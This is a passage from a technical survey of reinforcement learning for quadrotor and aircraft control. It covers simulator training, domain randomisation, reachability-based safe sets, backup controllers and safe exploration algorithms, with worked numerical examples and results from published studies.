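The team tested the model by feeding recorded motor commands into the simulator. The simulated motion stayed close to the real motion for about 200 milliseconds and then drifted away. Errors in the position of the centre of gravity had a particularly large effect. A policy can tolerate such drift because, like the older Crazyflie's planner, it receives new sensor readings at every step.

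The simulated drone then practised flying to a target. If it flew faster than 10 metres a second or rotated faster than about five turns a second, the attempt ended and it lost 300 points. The real drone later used the trained policy to fly between two points 6 metres apart in about two seconds each way. With a second policy for the flip itself, it completed a double backflip while moving only 1.8 metres vertically. Gräfe and colleagues do not report success rates or crash counts.

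### Eight months of practice

Besides making crashes harmless, a simulator can return the aircraft to an exact mid-air state, which nobody can do with a real flight. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* used this in its training method. The program flew its current policy, returned to a moment along that flight, tried a slightly different command, and let the policy continue from there. The simulator had no random noise, so any difference in the result came from the altered command. If the original flight lost 50 points from that moment on and the altered one lost 46, the new command was four points better.

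The policy commanded the thrust of each rotor directly. Its simulator was crude, with no drag and an inertia the team had never measured. Even so, the real drone steadied itself after a person threw it upside down at 5 metres a second. The simulated flights had started from random states, so training included attitudes that a pilot's demonstrations probably would not.

In *Towards Combining On-Off-Policy Methods for Real-World Applications*, Hu, Pi and colleagues (2019) estimate that this training took 2,150 million simulated steps, based on the 2017 team's video and description of its training. By their account, the simulated drone was still unstable after 100 million steps. At 0.01 seconds per step, the step length in Hu and colleagues' own simulator, 100 million steps amount to more than eleven days of non-stop flight, and 2,150 million to about 249 days. A real drone with a ten-minute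 battery would need nearly 36,000 charges to fly for that long.

Hu and colleagues needed about 10 million steps, or 28 hours at the same rate, to train a steady hover. Part of the saving came from knowing the drone's weight. Each motor's command started at a quarter of that weight, so the policy only had to learn adjustments around the hover thrust. In preliminary trials, a policy trained this way also flew a real drone.

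### Eighteen seconds of training

By 2023 training took less time than charging a battery. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2023), in *Learning to Fly in Seconds*, trained a policy for the older Crazyflie in 18 seconds on a laptop from 2020. It used about 300,000 simulated steps, which is 50 minutes of flight and roughly one seven-thousandth of the 2017 total. Their comparison with earlier work includes these results:

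| Year | What the policy commanded | Simulated steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Thrust of each rotor | 84 million | 30 hours |
| 2021 | Attitude and total thrust | 1 million | 27 minutes |
| 2022 | Thrust of each rotor | 16 million | 1.2 hours |
| 2023 | Rotation rates and total thrust | 100 million | 50 minutes |
| Eschmann and colleagues | Speed of each motor | 0.3 million | 18 seconds |

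The times come from different computers and tasks, so the number of steps is the better comparison.

Much of the saving came from the learning algorithm. It learns from steps that earlier versions of the policy collected, which most comparable methods discard. It also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the policy will do from each state. The critic is needed only during training, so it can use information that a real drone can't measure, such as the exact motor speeds and the disturbances acting on the drone.

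This Crazyflie's motors are slow, and a command may take 5 to 25 control steps to show its effect. The policy therefore receives its own recent commands as an input, as Lambert and colleagues' network does, and this requires no extra sensor.

If the reward only subtracts points, crashing early can be a policy's best option. A policy that loses one point per step loses 500 points in a 500-step flight but only 20 if it crashes after 20 steps. With a bonus of two points per step for staying in the air, it would earn 500 points for the long flight and 20 for the crash. Eschmann and colleagues added a bonus for staying in the air. They also began with light penalties for position errors and large commands, and increased them every 100,000 steps.

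Their simulator can compute 1,284 million steps, or about five months of flight, every second on a laptop's graphics processor. In 1.7 seconds, it could compute the 2,150 million steps used in 2017. Computing the physics no longer limits training, at least for a small drone without a camera.

Eschmann and colleagues made more than 300 real test flights to see how well such policies transfer. The trained policies were competitive with established controllers at following a flight path. During training, they kept the drone's physical properties fixed, but applied a random force and torque in each simulated flight and gave the policy noisy sensor readings. The 18-second training time does not include the time people spent measuring the Crazyflie and designing the reward.

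### Randomising too little or too much

Domain randomisation means training a policy on many simulated aircraft whose properties vary randomly within chosen ranges. If the real aircraft falls within those ranges, the policy has already been trained on similar ones. Bagnell and Schneider used the same idea when they optimised a helicopter policy over many plausible models.

Gräfe and colleagues varied the mass by up to 10% either way, and the inertia, motor response and thrust by up to 20%. They also moved the centre of gravity by up to a centimetre and misaligned the attitude readings by up to 15°. They trained policies with 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times this variation. The table shows each policy's average distance from its hover target and how much its motor commands fluctuated.

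| Controller | Mean distance from target | Fluctuation of motor commands |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, no randomisation | 285 mm | 0.020 |
| Policy, half | 100 mm | 0.025 |
| Policy, full | 43 mm | 0.020 |
| Policy, one and a half times | 71 mm | 0.055 |
| Drone's standard controller | 28 mm | 0.023 |

Even without randomisation, the drone flew level and stable. Most of its error was in height, which the team attributes to small differences in mass and thrust between the model and the drone. Suppose a policy adds 5 metres per second squared of upward acceleration for every metre the drone is too low, and the real rotors produce 5% less thrust than the simulated ones. The drone then settles about 10 centimetres below its target, where the extra command makes up for the missing thrust. A policy that reacts twice as strongly would settle about 5 centimetres below it. Training on drones with weak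 and strong rotors rewards this stronger reaction, while training on a single simulated drone does not.

Too much randomisation trains a policy for aircraft that don't exist. When the range was widened to one and a half times normal, the motor commands fluctuated almost three times as much and the drone hovered less accurately. Gräfe and colleagues did not adjust the reward for each setting, which might have narrowed the differences. They recommend varying mass, inertia, motor response and thrust by 10% to 20%, and say that a controller that only has to hold attitude may need less randomisation or none.

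Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026) give a more drastic example in *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one policy in undisturbed simulation and another under random forces and torques. The forces reached about a third of the weight of their 31.5-gram Crazyflie, and the largest torque would have the drone spinning at more than one turn a second within a tenth of a second. On the real drone, with no added load, the undisturbed policy had a position error of 74 millimetres. The policy trained with random disturbances had an error of 111 millimetres and made the drone shake so badly that the team considered it unsafe to test with heavier loads.

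Randomisation cut the error by a factor of almost seven in one experiment and increased it by half in the other. Gräfe and colleagues varied properties they had measured, by roughly as much as their measurements might have been wrong. Saj and colleagues added disturbances far larger than any the drone met in still air, so their policy learned to react violently to small errors.

### Measuring instead of randomising

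Accurate measurements can make much of this randomisation unnecessary. In *E2E-Fly*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did not randomise the physical properties of their two quadrotors, which weigh 470 and 750 grams without batteries. Instead, they calculated each drone's inertia from a detailed digital model, with an error of at most 10%, and measured the motors' thrust and response time on a test stand.

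They also measured delays. A command sent by radio from a computer on the ground took about 90 milliseconds to take effect, long enough for a drone turning at 200° a second to turn 18°. The policy made 30 decisions a second, so the team added a three-step delay to the simulator. According to Sun and colleagues, leaving such a delay out of training can make a real drone oscillate or lose control.

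Sun and colleagues' simulator can calculate exactly how a small change in each command would change the total reward, which ordinary reinforcement learning has to estimate from many attempts. Across four tasks, training took an average of 1,200 seconds with these calculations and 4,150 with the ordinary method. But the faster method can't learn from a fixed penalty for crashing, because that penalty stays at zero until impact. They instead used smooth penalties for distance, speed and rotation. Like a penalty for tilt, these supply prior knowledge.

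Before real flights, the team tested the trained policies in a second simulator, since a policy can exploit quirks of the one it trained in. They could also fly a real drone in an empty room while its policy responded to computer-generated obstacles, so hitting one caused no damage. The drone for riskier tests had no onboard computer and cost about $280, compared with $630 for the other.

Sun and colleagues' policies for six tasks, including hovering, landing and racing, flew on real drones without further learning. In simulation, the researchers measured a 100% success rate on three race tracks with obstacles, but they do not report how many real flights succeeded or crashed.

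Few of these studies count real failures, but *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* does, for a drone that takes off from any resting position on the ground. Its policy trained for about 30 minutes with thrust and inertia varied by up to 10%, and succeeded in 95% of simulated attempts. The real drone recovered without a crash in 10 out of 10 attempts in still air, 8 out of 10 in wind and 8 out of 10 with added weight. With only ten attempts, the true failure rate in still air could be as high as 26% (95% confidence). The real drone also drifted further sideways, by an average of 0.53 metres in still air compared with 0.35 in simulation. The team attributes this to the sensor that estimates sideways motion from images of the ground, which becomes unreliable under some conditions.

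Much of the policy's success depended on the conventional controller beneath it. When the team replaced that controller with a simpler one, the drone carrying added weight recovered in only 4 of 10 attempts. In simulation, a policy that commanded the motor speeds directly succeeded in only 69% of attempts.

### How much knowledge a simulator contains

A simulator is itself prior knowledge, so none of these drones learned from scratch by the definition used here. But simulators can differ greatly in how much prior knowledge they contain. Some of it applies to a whole class of vehicles. For example, every quadrotor is a rigid body pulled down by gravity and pushed by four rotors along the same axis. The rest is specific to one drone, such as its mass or motor delay.

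How much the simulator must contain about the particular drone depends on what the policy commands. In the classification that Eschmann and colleagues propose, each level in the table needs the facts in its own row and in all the rows above it:

| The policy commands | Additional facts about the drone |
|---|---|
| Attitude and total thrust | Mass |
| Rotation rates and total thrust | None |
| Torque and total thrust | Moments of inertia |
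| Thrust of each rotor | Positions of the rotors |
| Speed of each rotor | How thrust and torque depend on rotor speed |
| Speed setpoint of each motor | Motor delay |
| Power to each motor | Battery level |

A policy that commands rotation rates can train in a simulator given little more than the drone's mass, but the real drone then needs a working controller to produce those rates. Someone has tuned that controller to the drone, so it contains the knowledge of the drone that the simulator lacks. The fall-recovery policy and the policies of Sun and colleagues all worked this way.

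With randomisation, engineers need to know less about a particular drone, because a range is easier to supply than an exact value. RAPTOR (2025) aims for a single policy that can fly many kinds of quadrotor. According to Saj and colleagues, it trains hundreds of specialised controllers and then one policy to imitate them all, which takes a lot of computing. Such a policy could remove the need to measure each new quadrotor, but it would still depend on the physics that all quadrotors share.

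For an unconventional aircraft, that shared physics may not be available. The equations for a rigid body under gravity still apply, but the forces from the air are harder to model. Small quadrotors are especially easy to simulate because, at low speed, almost all of those forces come from the rotors. Gräfe and colleagues left out drag on the body and still got good performance at up to about 3 metres a second. But engineers understand little about the air forces on a Woodstock glider at its release, so a policy that practised the release for months of simulated flight could learn only the simulator's mistakes.

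Randomisation can't add an effect that the equations leave out, and the true value of a known effect may lie outside the chosen range. The Bat-4's pitching moment had a slope of −0.33 at an angle of attack of 5°, which made the aeroplane stable. Varying this slope by 20% gives values from −0.26 to −0.40, all stable. The destabilised E1 had a positive slope, so its initial model had the wrong sign, and a 20% range around that model would not have included the real aeroplane. A range wide enough to include both signs would require one policy to fly stable and unstable aeroplanes, with the risk of overreaction that Saj and colleagues found.

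### Correcting the simulator with a few real flights

When a simulator is wrong in a limited way, a little real data can correct it. In a method Abbeel, Quigley and Ng proposed in 2006, the program tries its policy on the real vehicle and records what happens. At each moment of the recording, it corrects the simulator by adding the difference between the real motion and the predicted motion. Given the same commands, the corrected simulator reproduces the recorded trial exactly. The program uses it to work out how a small change to the policy would alter the result, tries the improved policy on the vehicle, and repeats the process.

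The simulator therefore only has to estimate roughly how a change in the commands will affect the motion, even if it predicts the motion itself incorrectly. Suppose a drone accelerates downward at 0.5 metres per second squared at the thrust that should make it hover. The simulator assumes that one extra unit of thrust adds 1 metre per second squared of upward acceleration, but on the real drone it adds only 0.8. The program adds half a unit, which reduces the downward acceleration to 0.1. After another real flight, a second correction reduces it to 0.02. Each correction removes 80% of the error, even though the simulator is still wrong about the thrust.

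If the simulator had the direction wrong, so that more thrust made the real drone sink faster, each correction would increase the error. With a true effect of −0.8, the error would grow from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 1.62. The error also grows if the real effect is more than twice as strong as the simulated one. The method can correct many mistakes in the size of the effect, but not a reversed sign like the one in the E1's first model.

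Saj and colleagues used three brief real flights to correct a program trained on about 60,000 simulated flights. The program estimated the outside forces and torques on a drone from its recent motion and motor commands, and a policy used the estimates to compensate. On the real drone, the program estimated a constant force even when nothing was disturbing the drone, because of differences from the simulation such as worn motors or slightly uneven weight distribution. The team fitted a straight line between the estimated and expected values. The slope was about 1, so the errors were almost entirely a fixed offset that the team could subtract.

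The controller also corrects the drone's height in flight by adding a small fraction of the current height error to its estimate of the vertical force at each step. A drone that stays too low therefore gradually receives more thrust. This removes the kind of error that made the drone hover in the wrong place when its policy was trained without randomisation.

With both corrections, the position error was 24 millimetres without a load and 30 with a load of a quarter of the drone's weight. The policy trained in undisturbed simulation had errors of 74 and 160. In both cases, a version that received calculated forces did slightly worse than the one that received estimates. Saj and colleagues suggest that their calculations were a little inaccurate, since a load never sits exactly where it is meant to.

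The estimator assumes that all four motors respond alike, and Saj and colleagues warn that uneven wear could make its estimates less accurate. After a crash, Lambert and colleagues' Crazyflie needed hover settings more than 10% different from before, so a drone like that Crazyflie would probably need new calibration flights after every hard landing.

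## Keeping the aircraft where it can still recover

Training in simulation reduces the number of mistakes a policy makes in the air, but it can't stop a mistake in progress. A trusted backup controller can do this if it takes over early enough. The learner flies freely inside the safe set, the states from which some known control can still prevent a crash. At the edge of the set, the backup controller takes over, steers the aircraft back inside and returns control to the learner. Automatic takeover systems on crewed aircraft work similarly.

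The safe set leaves out many states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A drone half a metre above the floor and descending at 3 metres a second is undamaged, but if its motors can slow it by only 4 metres per second squared, it will hit the floor even at full thrust. An override that responds only to height can't distinguish this drone from one hovering safely at the same height.

Jeremy Gillula of the University of California, Berkeley, presented an early version of the idea in a seminar at GRASP, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. He paired a reinforcement learning program with a second controller, which allowed only commands that were safe even under the worst disturbance.

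### How ignorance shrinks the safe set

Let a be the largest upward acceleration the motors can produce after cancelling gravity. Let d be the disturbance bound, the largest acceleration the engineers think their model might have missed, for example from wind or a weak battery. In the worst case the drone slows at only a − d, so it needs a height of v²/(2(a − d)) to stop a descent at speed v. The table uses a = 4 metres per second squared.

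| Disturbance bound d (m/s²) | Height needed to stop from 3 m/s | Fastest safe descent at 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 m | 2.8 m/s |
| 1 | 1.5 m | 2.4 m/s |
| 3 | 4.5 m | 1.4 m/s |

The height needed to guarantee a stop rises steeply as d approaches a. At d = 4, the motors might only just cancel the disturbance, so no height is enough.

The real disturbance may be zero in every row. The drone in the last row has to fly slowly only because nobody has ruled out a larger disturbance. A slow drone also collects no data about fast descents, so its engineers may not learn about the conditions that a wider safe set would add.

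Slow motors increase the height a drone needs to recover. If thrust builds up with a time constant of 0.15 seconds, a drone descending at 3 metres a second needs about 0.4 metres more than the table shows.

### A game against the worst disturbance

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the safe set for more complicated motion. It treats flight as a game in which the controller tries to keep the aircraft away from forbidden states and an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance that does the most harm. A controller that wins against this opponent also copes with any milder disturbance within the same bound. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, use this equation:

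min{ l(x) − V(x,t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d [∂V/∂x · f(x,u,d)] } = 0, with V(x,T) = l(x)

- x is the state, t the time and T the end of the period considered.
- l(x) is the present margin. It is positive in acceptable states and negative in forbidden ones. For a drone above a floor, it can simply be the height.
- V(x,t) is the smallest margin the aircraft will reach between t and T if both players choose as well as they can.
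- f(x,u,d) is the rate at which the state changes under control input u and disturbance d.
- ∂V/∂x · f is the rate at which V changes because the aircraft moves, and ∂V/∂t is the rate at which it changes because less time remains.
- max_u min_d means that the controller picks the input that raises V most, while the opponent picks the disturbance that lowers it most.

The outer minimum is zero, so neither quantity inside it can be negative and at least one must be zero. The first can't be negative because the worst margin from now on can't be better than the present one. The second is zero while the worst moment is still ahead, because V then stays constant when both players choose their best moves. At time T there is no future left, so V equals the present margin. A computer starts from there and works backwards until V stops changing. The safe set contains every state where V is at least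 zero.

For the descending drone, with only the floor to avoid, the solution is V = h − v²/(2(a − d)), where h is the height and the second term is the stopping distance. At a height of 2 metres and a descent speed of 3 metres a second, with a = 4 and d = 1, V is 0.5, so the drone would stop half a metre above the floor. As it brakes, its height and stopping distance shrink by the same amount, which keeps V constant. The backup controller commands full thrust, the input that achieves the maximum.

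Fisac and colleagues let the learner act wherever V is positive and apply the backup input everywhere else. They call this least restrictive because the learner keeps control everywhere except at the edge of the region where V is positive.

The calculation needs a grid of states, which is manageable for two quantities, height and speed, but far too large for a helicopter's twelve. Newer methods replace the grid with a neural network that estimates V. *ConDR* (2026) tested such an estimate, designed to err on the cautious side, on a simulated quadrotor with 13 state quantities. The backup controller took over on 1.4% of steps, versus 0.6% with DeepReach, an earlier network method.

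### Learning the bound in flight

In *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014), Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues replaced a pessimistic bound with one that their drone learned in flight. Their program subtracts the acceleration that the model predicts from the acceleration it measures, and treats the difference as the disturbance at that state. It then fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and its uncertainty at every point. (Engineers also use Gaussian processes to tune controller gains.)

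A Gaussian process assumes that nearby states have similar disturbances. Suppose that before any flight, the program's estimate of the disturbance is 0 with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second squared, and the disturbance varies over distances of about half a metre. The program then measures a disturbance of 0.8 at a height of 1 metre, with a measurement error of 0.1.

| Height | Predicted disturbance | Range of two standard deviations |
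|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 | −1.1 to 2.1 |
| 2.5 m | 0.0 | −2.0 to 2.0 |

At 1 metre the bound has fallen from 2 to 1. If measurements all the way down gave the same result, the aircraft would need 1.5 metres of height to stop from 3 metres a second, instead of 2.3 metres. At 2.5 metres, the program has learned almost nothing from the measurement.

The accuracy of the range depends on the assumption about how quickly the disturbance varies with height. The program also uses the data to estimate the distance over which the disturbance changes significantly. If it has few measurements and overestimates this distance, it will be too confident about heights it has not visited.

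Akametalu and colleagues therefore added a check during flight. The program compares each measured disturbance with the predicted range and calculates a reliability margin, which is 1 at the centre of the range, 0 at the edge and negative outside. If the margin falls below 0.1, the backup controller takes over and the current value of V becomes the new minimum. For example, if the drone would have stopped half a metre above the floor at that moment, it must from then on be able to stop at least that high.

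This can keep the drone safe even if part of the model is wrong. The drone has to cross the edge of a set of states to leave it, so the bound on disturbances only needs to be right along that edge. If air near the floor disturbs the drone more than the bound allows, but the bound holds higher up, a smaller set that stays above the disturbed air is still safe.

Akametalu and colleagues tested the program on the altitude of a Pelican quadrotor, which a motion-capture system tracked. The drone followed a 60-second path that deliberately led towards the floor and the ceiling. On the first run, it flew with a cautious bound. The safe set the program calculated from that run's data was too large, and five seconds into the second run the measured disturbance approached the edge of its predicted range. The program shrank the safe set several times, and the drone stayed inside it. A third set, based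 on more data, was between the first two in size.

In a further experiment, Akametalu and colleagues started with a bound that was ten times smaller and wrong everywhere, and made one flight with the check and one without. Without the check, the drone hit the ground twice under a standard reachability controller. With it, the drone detected the error at once, retreated to the safest state it could find, and calculated a new set about as large as the one from the cautious bound.

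### From free fall to level flight

Fisac and colleagues combined these parts in three experiments with two quadrotors. In all of them, an existing onboard controller kept the drone from tilting or drifting sideways, so the learner controlled only vertical motion. To find how the thrust command changed the lift, the team put each drone on a scale and measured how much lighter it became at different commands.

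In the first experiment, a Pelican drone started in mid-air with all the learner's gains set to zero, and immediately fell. The backup controller, which assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 metres per second squared in either direction, gave full thrust near the floor and stopped the fall. For many seconds the learner regained control only briefly before the backup intervened again. After about 40 seconds the learner made the drone climb, and after 60 the drone was roughly following its path between heights of 0.1 and 1.5 metres. The backup then intervened only in fast descents.

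The backup also slowed the learning. The learning algorithm improves by observing the results of its own commands, so it learned little while the backup was flying. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, Akametalu and colleagues added a penalty that grew without limit as the cart approached the edge of its safe set. The cart learned faster and its backup intervened less often.

In the second experiment, the Pelican began with hand-tuned gains and updated its own safe set. After ten seconds of flight, the program took about two seconds to calculate a new set, which was again too large. Because the measured disturbances were near the model's limits, the check kept the drone away from the floor. Ten more seconds of data gave a better set, and the drone resumed following its path. It sometimes flew outside the first, cautious set but always stayed inside the final one.

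In the third experiment, the team used a lighter quadrotor, the Hummingbird, with a bound of 2 metres per second squared. After about 45 seconds they switched on a fan near the floor. The bound had amply covered the model's errors until then, but the wind disturbed the drone's vertical motion and made the onboard controller work harder to keep it steady. The drone hit the ground repeatedly without the check, but with it, the drone avoided the windy region for the rest of the flight.

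The mathematical guarantee behind the check is weaker than these results suggest, because it covers only a short time ahead. Suppose the measured disturbance is 0.5 inside the bound, and that gap could shrink by up to 1 for every metre the drone moves. At 2 metres a second, the bound is guaranteed to hold for only another quarter of a second, but a drone that can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared needs 0.8 seconds to stop. Fisac and colleagues describe the check as a best effort beyond its strict guarantee, and this was enough in their flights.

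### Looking for a way back before each action

SHERPA, short for Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm, doesn't need to calculate the whole safe set. In *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2018), Mannucci, Van Kampen and colleagues have it search for a backup manoeuvre before each exploratory action:

1. The program picks an action and predicts the range of states it might lead to, using upper and lower limits on how the aircraft responds.
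2. It checks that no state in this range is known to be dangerous. A sensor warns of a fatal state within a certain distance, although it may not show exactly where.
3. It searches for commands that would bring the aircraft from there close to a state it has already visited, along a path that is also safe.
4. If it finds none, it discards the action and tries another.

The result is a cautious learner that avoids extreme commands, because they usually take an aircraft far from the states it has visited.

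Wide limits on the aircraft's acceleration make it hard to find a backup manoeuvre even when one exists. If the acceleration is uncertain by 1 metre per second squared in either direction, a fixed sequence of commands leaves the position uncertain by 0.5 metres after one second and 2 metres after two. To be sure of returning to within 25 centimetres of an earlier position, the aircraft would have to finish the manoeuvre within about 0.7 seconds.

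For aircraft whose dynamics are too complex for SHERPA, a second algorithm, OptiSHERPA, chooses the action with the best safety score. In *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016) explain how to calculate such scores. Their program divides the states into tiles and works out which tiles each action might lead to. One score rates explored and safe tiles far above uncertain ones, and fatal tiles lowest. Another reflects how much of the nearby area the aircraft has already explored.

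The tiles must be small enough for the length of each time step. If a drone moves 0.1 metres in a step and the tiles are 1 metre wide, only some starting points in a tile lead into the next one. The program then assumes the drone could reach the next tile from any starting point, so after ten steps it calculates that the drone may have crossed ten tiles, although the drone has moved only 1 metre.

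All of these tests were simulated. SHERPA kept a simplified quadrotor out of dangerous states, and OptiSHERPA controlled an aircraft's altitude. The 2016 paper used the scores to navigate a quadrotor and to control an aircraft's elevator.

SHERPA doesn't need a backup controller that works everywhere, but it does need limits on the dynamics. De Buysscher, Pollack and van Kampen (2022), in *Safe Curriculum Learning for Linear Systems with Parametric Unknowns*, call this requirement a considerable drawback. Their program estimates the model during flight while the learner progresses through increasingly difficult tasks. In simulation, it safely learned to control a quadrotor's altitude and attitude. The simulated quadrotor obeyed simplified linear equations that treated each kind of motion as independent, which made it much easier to control than a real drone.

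### Being able to get home

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel base their definition of safety on how people learn. A novice helicopter pilot lifts off slightly, puts the helicopter down again, and repeats this several times before going higher. At first the pilot stays low enough to land safely just by shutting the helicopter down.

Moldovan and Abbeel turn this into a condition on the exploration policy. If someone recalls the aircraft at a random time T, there must be a return policy that brings it home with probability at least δ:

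E[ P(the return policy reaches s₀ from S_T) ] ≥ δ

Here s₀ is the home state and S_T is the aircraft's state when it is recalled. E averages over both the flights the exploration policy might produce and the models that might describe the aircraft, weighted by their probabilities.

The same return policy has to work for all the plausible models. Suppose two models are equally likely, and the way home is to the left in one and to the right in the other. A way home exists in both, but a return policy that goes directly left or directly right succeeds in only one, so its probability of getting the aircraft home is 0.5.

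Planning with an average model can also be dangerous. Suppose a stopped engine will either restart at the first attempt or never restart, with equal probability. In the average model each attempt works half the time, so at least one of ten attempts seems almost certain to succeed, but the true probability is still 0.5.

The required probability also has to be very high if the aircraft flies often. If δ = 0.99 for each flight and the flights are independent, the chance of returning from all of 100 flights is only 37%.

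Deciding whether any safe exploration policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check. Their program first finds the policy with the best chance of getting home, allowing for uncertainty, and then the best exploration policy that meets the condition.

They tested it on a simulated Mars rover, using satellite maps of 2 square kilometres of terrain. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45° but climb only 5°, so it could enter a crater and be unable to leave. They measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain.

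| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety condition | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety condition learned least because it soon got stuck. Planning each safe step took about 5 to 11 seconds on average, which is fast enough for a slow rover but too slow for an aircraft making 50 decisions a second. Fisac and colleagues say that grid experiments like these don't capture how quickly the dynamics can become critical on many real machines.

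*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the return condition with statistical predictions of which states are safe. The learner starts from a set of states known to be safe. It adds a state only if it predicts that the state is safe, can reach it in one step, and can return from it through other safe states.

### What someone has to know first

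Every guarantee above assumes at least one of a bound, an initial safe region or a backup, but an aircraft that learns from scratch has none of them.

| Method | What the designers supply |
|---|---|
| Fisac and colleagues | Equations of vertical motion, a disturbance bound and a controller for sideways motion |
| Mannucci and colleagues | Limits on the dynamics and a sensor that warns of danger |
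| *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* | A home state and probabilities for all the models considered possible |
| *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* | A first set of safe states |

In the stopping example, if nobody knows anything about the drone, there is no finite d, so no height is safe. Nobody knows a either, or even whether a larger motor command pushes the drone up.

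Fisac and colleagues answer that designers of real machines always know something, and that an approximate model is enough if the bound covers its errors. The bound can be looser if the motors are stronger. The Crazyflie that Gräfe and colleagues flew can lift about three times its weight, so it can accelerate upwards at about 20 metres per second squared. Even if the bound were as large as gravity, it could stop a descent of 3 metres a second in about half a metre. A heavily loaded drone that can accelerate upwards at only 1 metre per second squared would have no safe set with a bound of the same size.

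Crude bounds also have to be pessimistic. Fisac and colleagues' crude bound of 1.5 metres per second squared kept a completely untrained learner off the floor, but the bound that was ten times too small led to two collisions.

A constant bound doesn't work for some errors. The initial model of NASA's destabilised E1 had the wrong sign for stability in pitch, so its error grew with the angle of attack. A bound wide enough at 2° could be too narrow at 10°.

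Cutting the power is a backup that requires very little knowledge, so an aircraft can use it when it first starts learning. It always brings a hovering drone down, and from 20 centimetres the drone hits the ground at only 2 metres a second. A small drone could rely on this backup to collect its first data without a model, if it stayed nearly level. But the backup is useful only at heights from which a fall does no harm, and for a 50-kilogram helicopter there may be hardly any such heights.

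### Tests of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently flight-tested crude bounds on drones that already had working controllers. Many of these tests use a barrier function, a number that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region. A program called a filter checks each command before it reaches the motors and limits how fast this number can fall, in proportion to its current value. If the limit is twice the current value per second, a drone with 0.5 metres of margin can lose it at up to 1 metre per second, and one with 0.1 metres at up to 0.2 metres per second. The filter chooses the allowed command closest to the one the learner or pilot wanted, so it corrects the flight gradually.

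The filter in *LBA-CBF* (2026) starts with a crude bound, assuming only that the horizontal force from the wind is at most 0.2 newtons along each axis, about three quarters of the weight of a 27-gram Crazyflie. At each step, it compares 250,000 possible forces within this range and keeps the one that best explains the drone's last three steps of motion. A Crazyflie flew with this filter near a cylindrical obstacle, both in wind and with a payload swinging beneath it. For the payload flight, the team halved the limit because the payload produced smaller forces. The filter kept the drone safe in that flight even though the disturbance never stopped changing.

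This is good evidence that a rough bound can be enough for a light drone, but the test conditions were favorable. A conventional controller flew the drone, a motion-capture system measured its position, and the filter handled only horizontal motion around one upright obstacle.

In other tests, small errors used up the safety margin. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a real quadrotor flew at about 1 metre a second through a hallway full of obstacles. It met all its original constraints, but the combined barrier function sometimes fell slightly below zero, which the paper attributes to modelling errors and changing sensor readings. In ground-robot experiments for *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the learned safety value also became slightly negative at times. A buffer zone around each obstacle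 kept the robot from hitting anything. The same filter guided a Crazyflie with four laser range sensors past obstacles, but the paper calls this flight a demonstration and gives no statistics.

A drone without such a buffer has no margin for these errors. In the simulations in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026), the quadrotor's smallest distance to an obstacle was between 0 and 1 millimetre. When its acceleration limits were tight, sometimes no available command met the safety condition, as in the stopping example, where a drone that brakes too weakly has no safe option left.

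Two methods from 2026 try to use even less prior knowledge. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) combine a Gaussian process with a backup policy and claim a provable lower bound on safety for unknown dynamics, but the designer still has to supply the backup policy.

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues let the program learn the backup as well. The program receives a definition of failure and some recorded data, and uses the data to train a group of neural networks to predict what the machine will do. It considers a prediction uncertain where the networks disagree. It then trains a filter inside this learned model, with a reward of 1 for every step that stays in safe and certain states and a large penalty for leaving them. Ng and colleagues' helicopter simulator used a similar penalty for leaving the region that the pilot's data covered.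 As the filtered learner collects more data, the uncertain region shrinks and the filter permits more actions.

The method reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with other recent methods, but did not eliminate them. It was tested on a simulated pole on a cart and a simulated walking robot, both of which can be restarted after a fall. With an aircraft, someone would also have to fly it to collect the first data. Lambert and colleagues collected their Crazyflie's first data by sending it random motor commands, before they had a model with which to train such a filter.

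## Starting from a cautious controller and widening its limits

A controller that can already fly the aircraft, even badly, can collect a learning program's first data more safely than random motor commands. The program can then start from that controller, make a small change to it, check whether the aircraft still flies acceptably, and use the result to set a limit on the next change.

### A rule for which settings to try

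Engineers usually tune a controller's gains by hand during test flights, but the SafeOpt algorithm does this automatically. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used it on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a hobby drone, without a model of it.

SafeOpt gives every test flight a score and fits a Gaussian process to the scores to predict how untried settings will do. It may fly a setting a only if

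μ(a) − βσ(a) ≥ J_min

Here μ(a) is the predicted score, σ(a) is its standard deviation, β is a multiple that the designer chooses, and J_min is the lowest acceptable score. The table uses J_min = 0.5 and β = 2, the value of β that Berkenkamp and colleagues used in flight.

| Setting | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Score minus twice the uncertainty | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes |
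| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | No |
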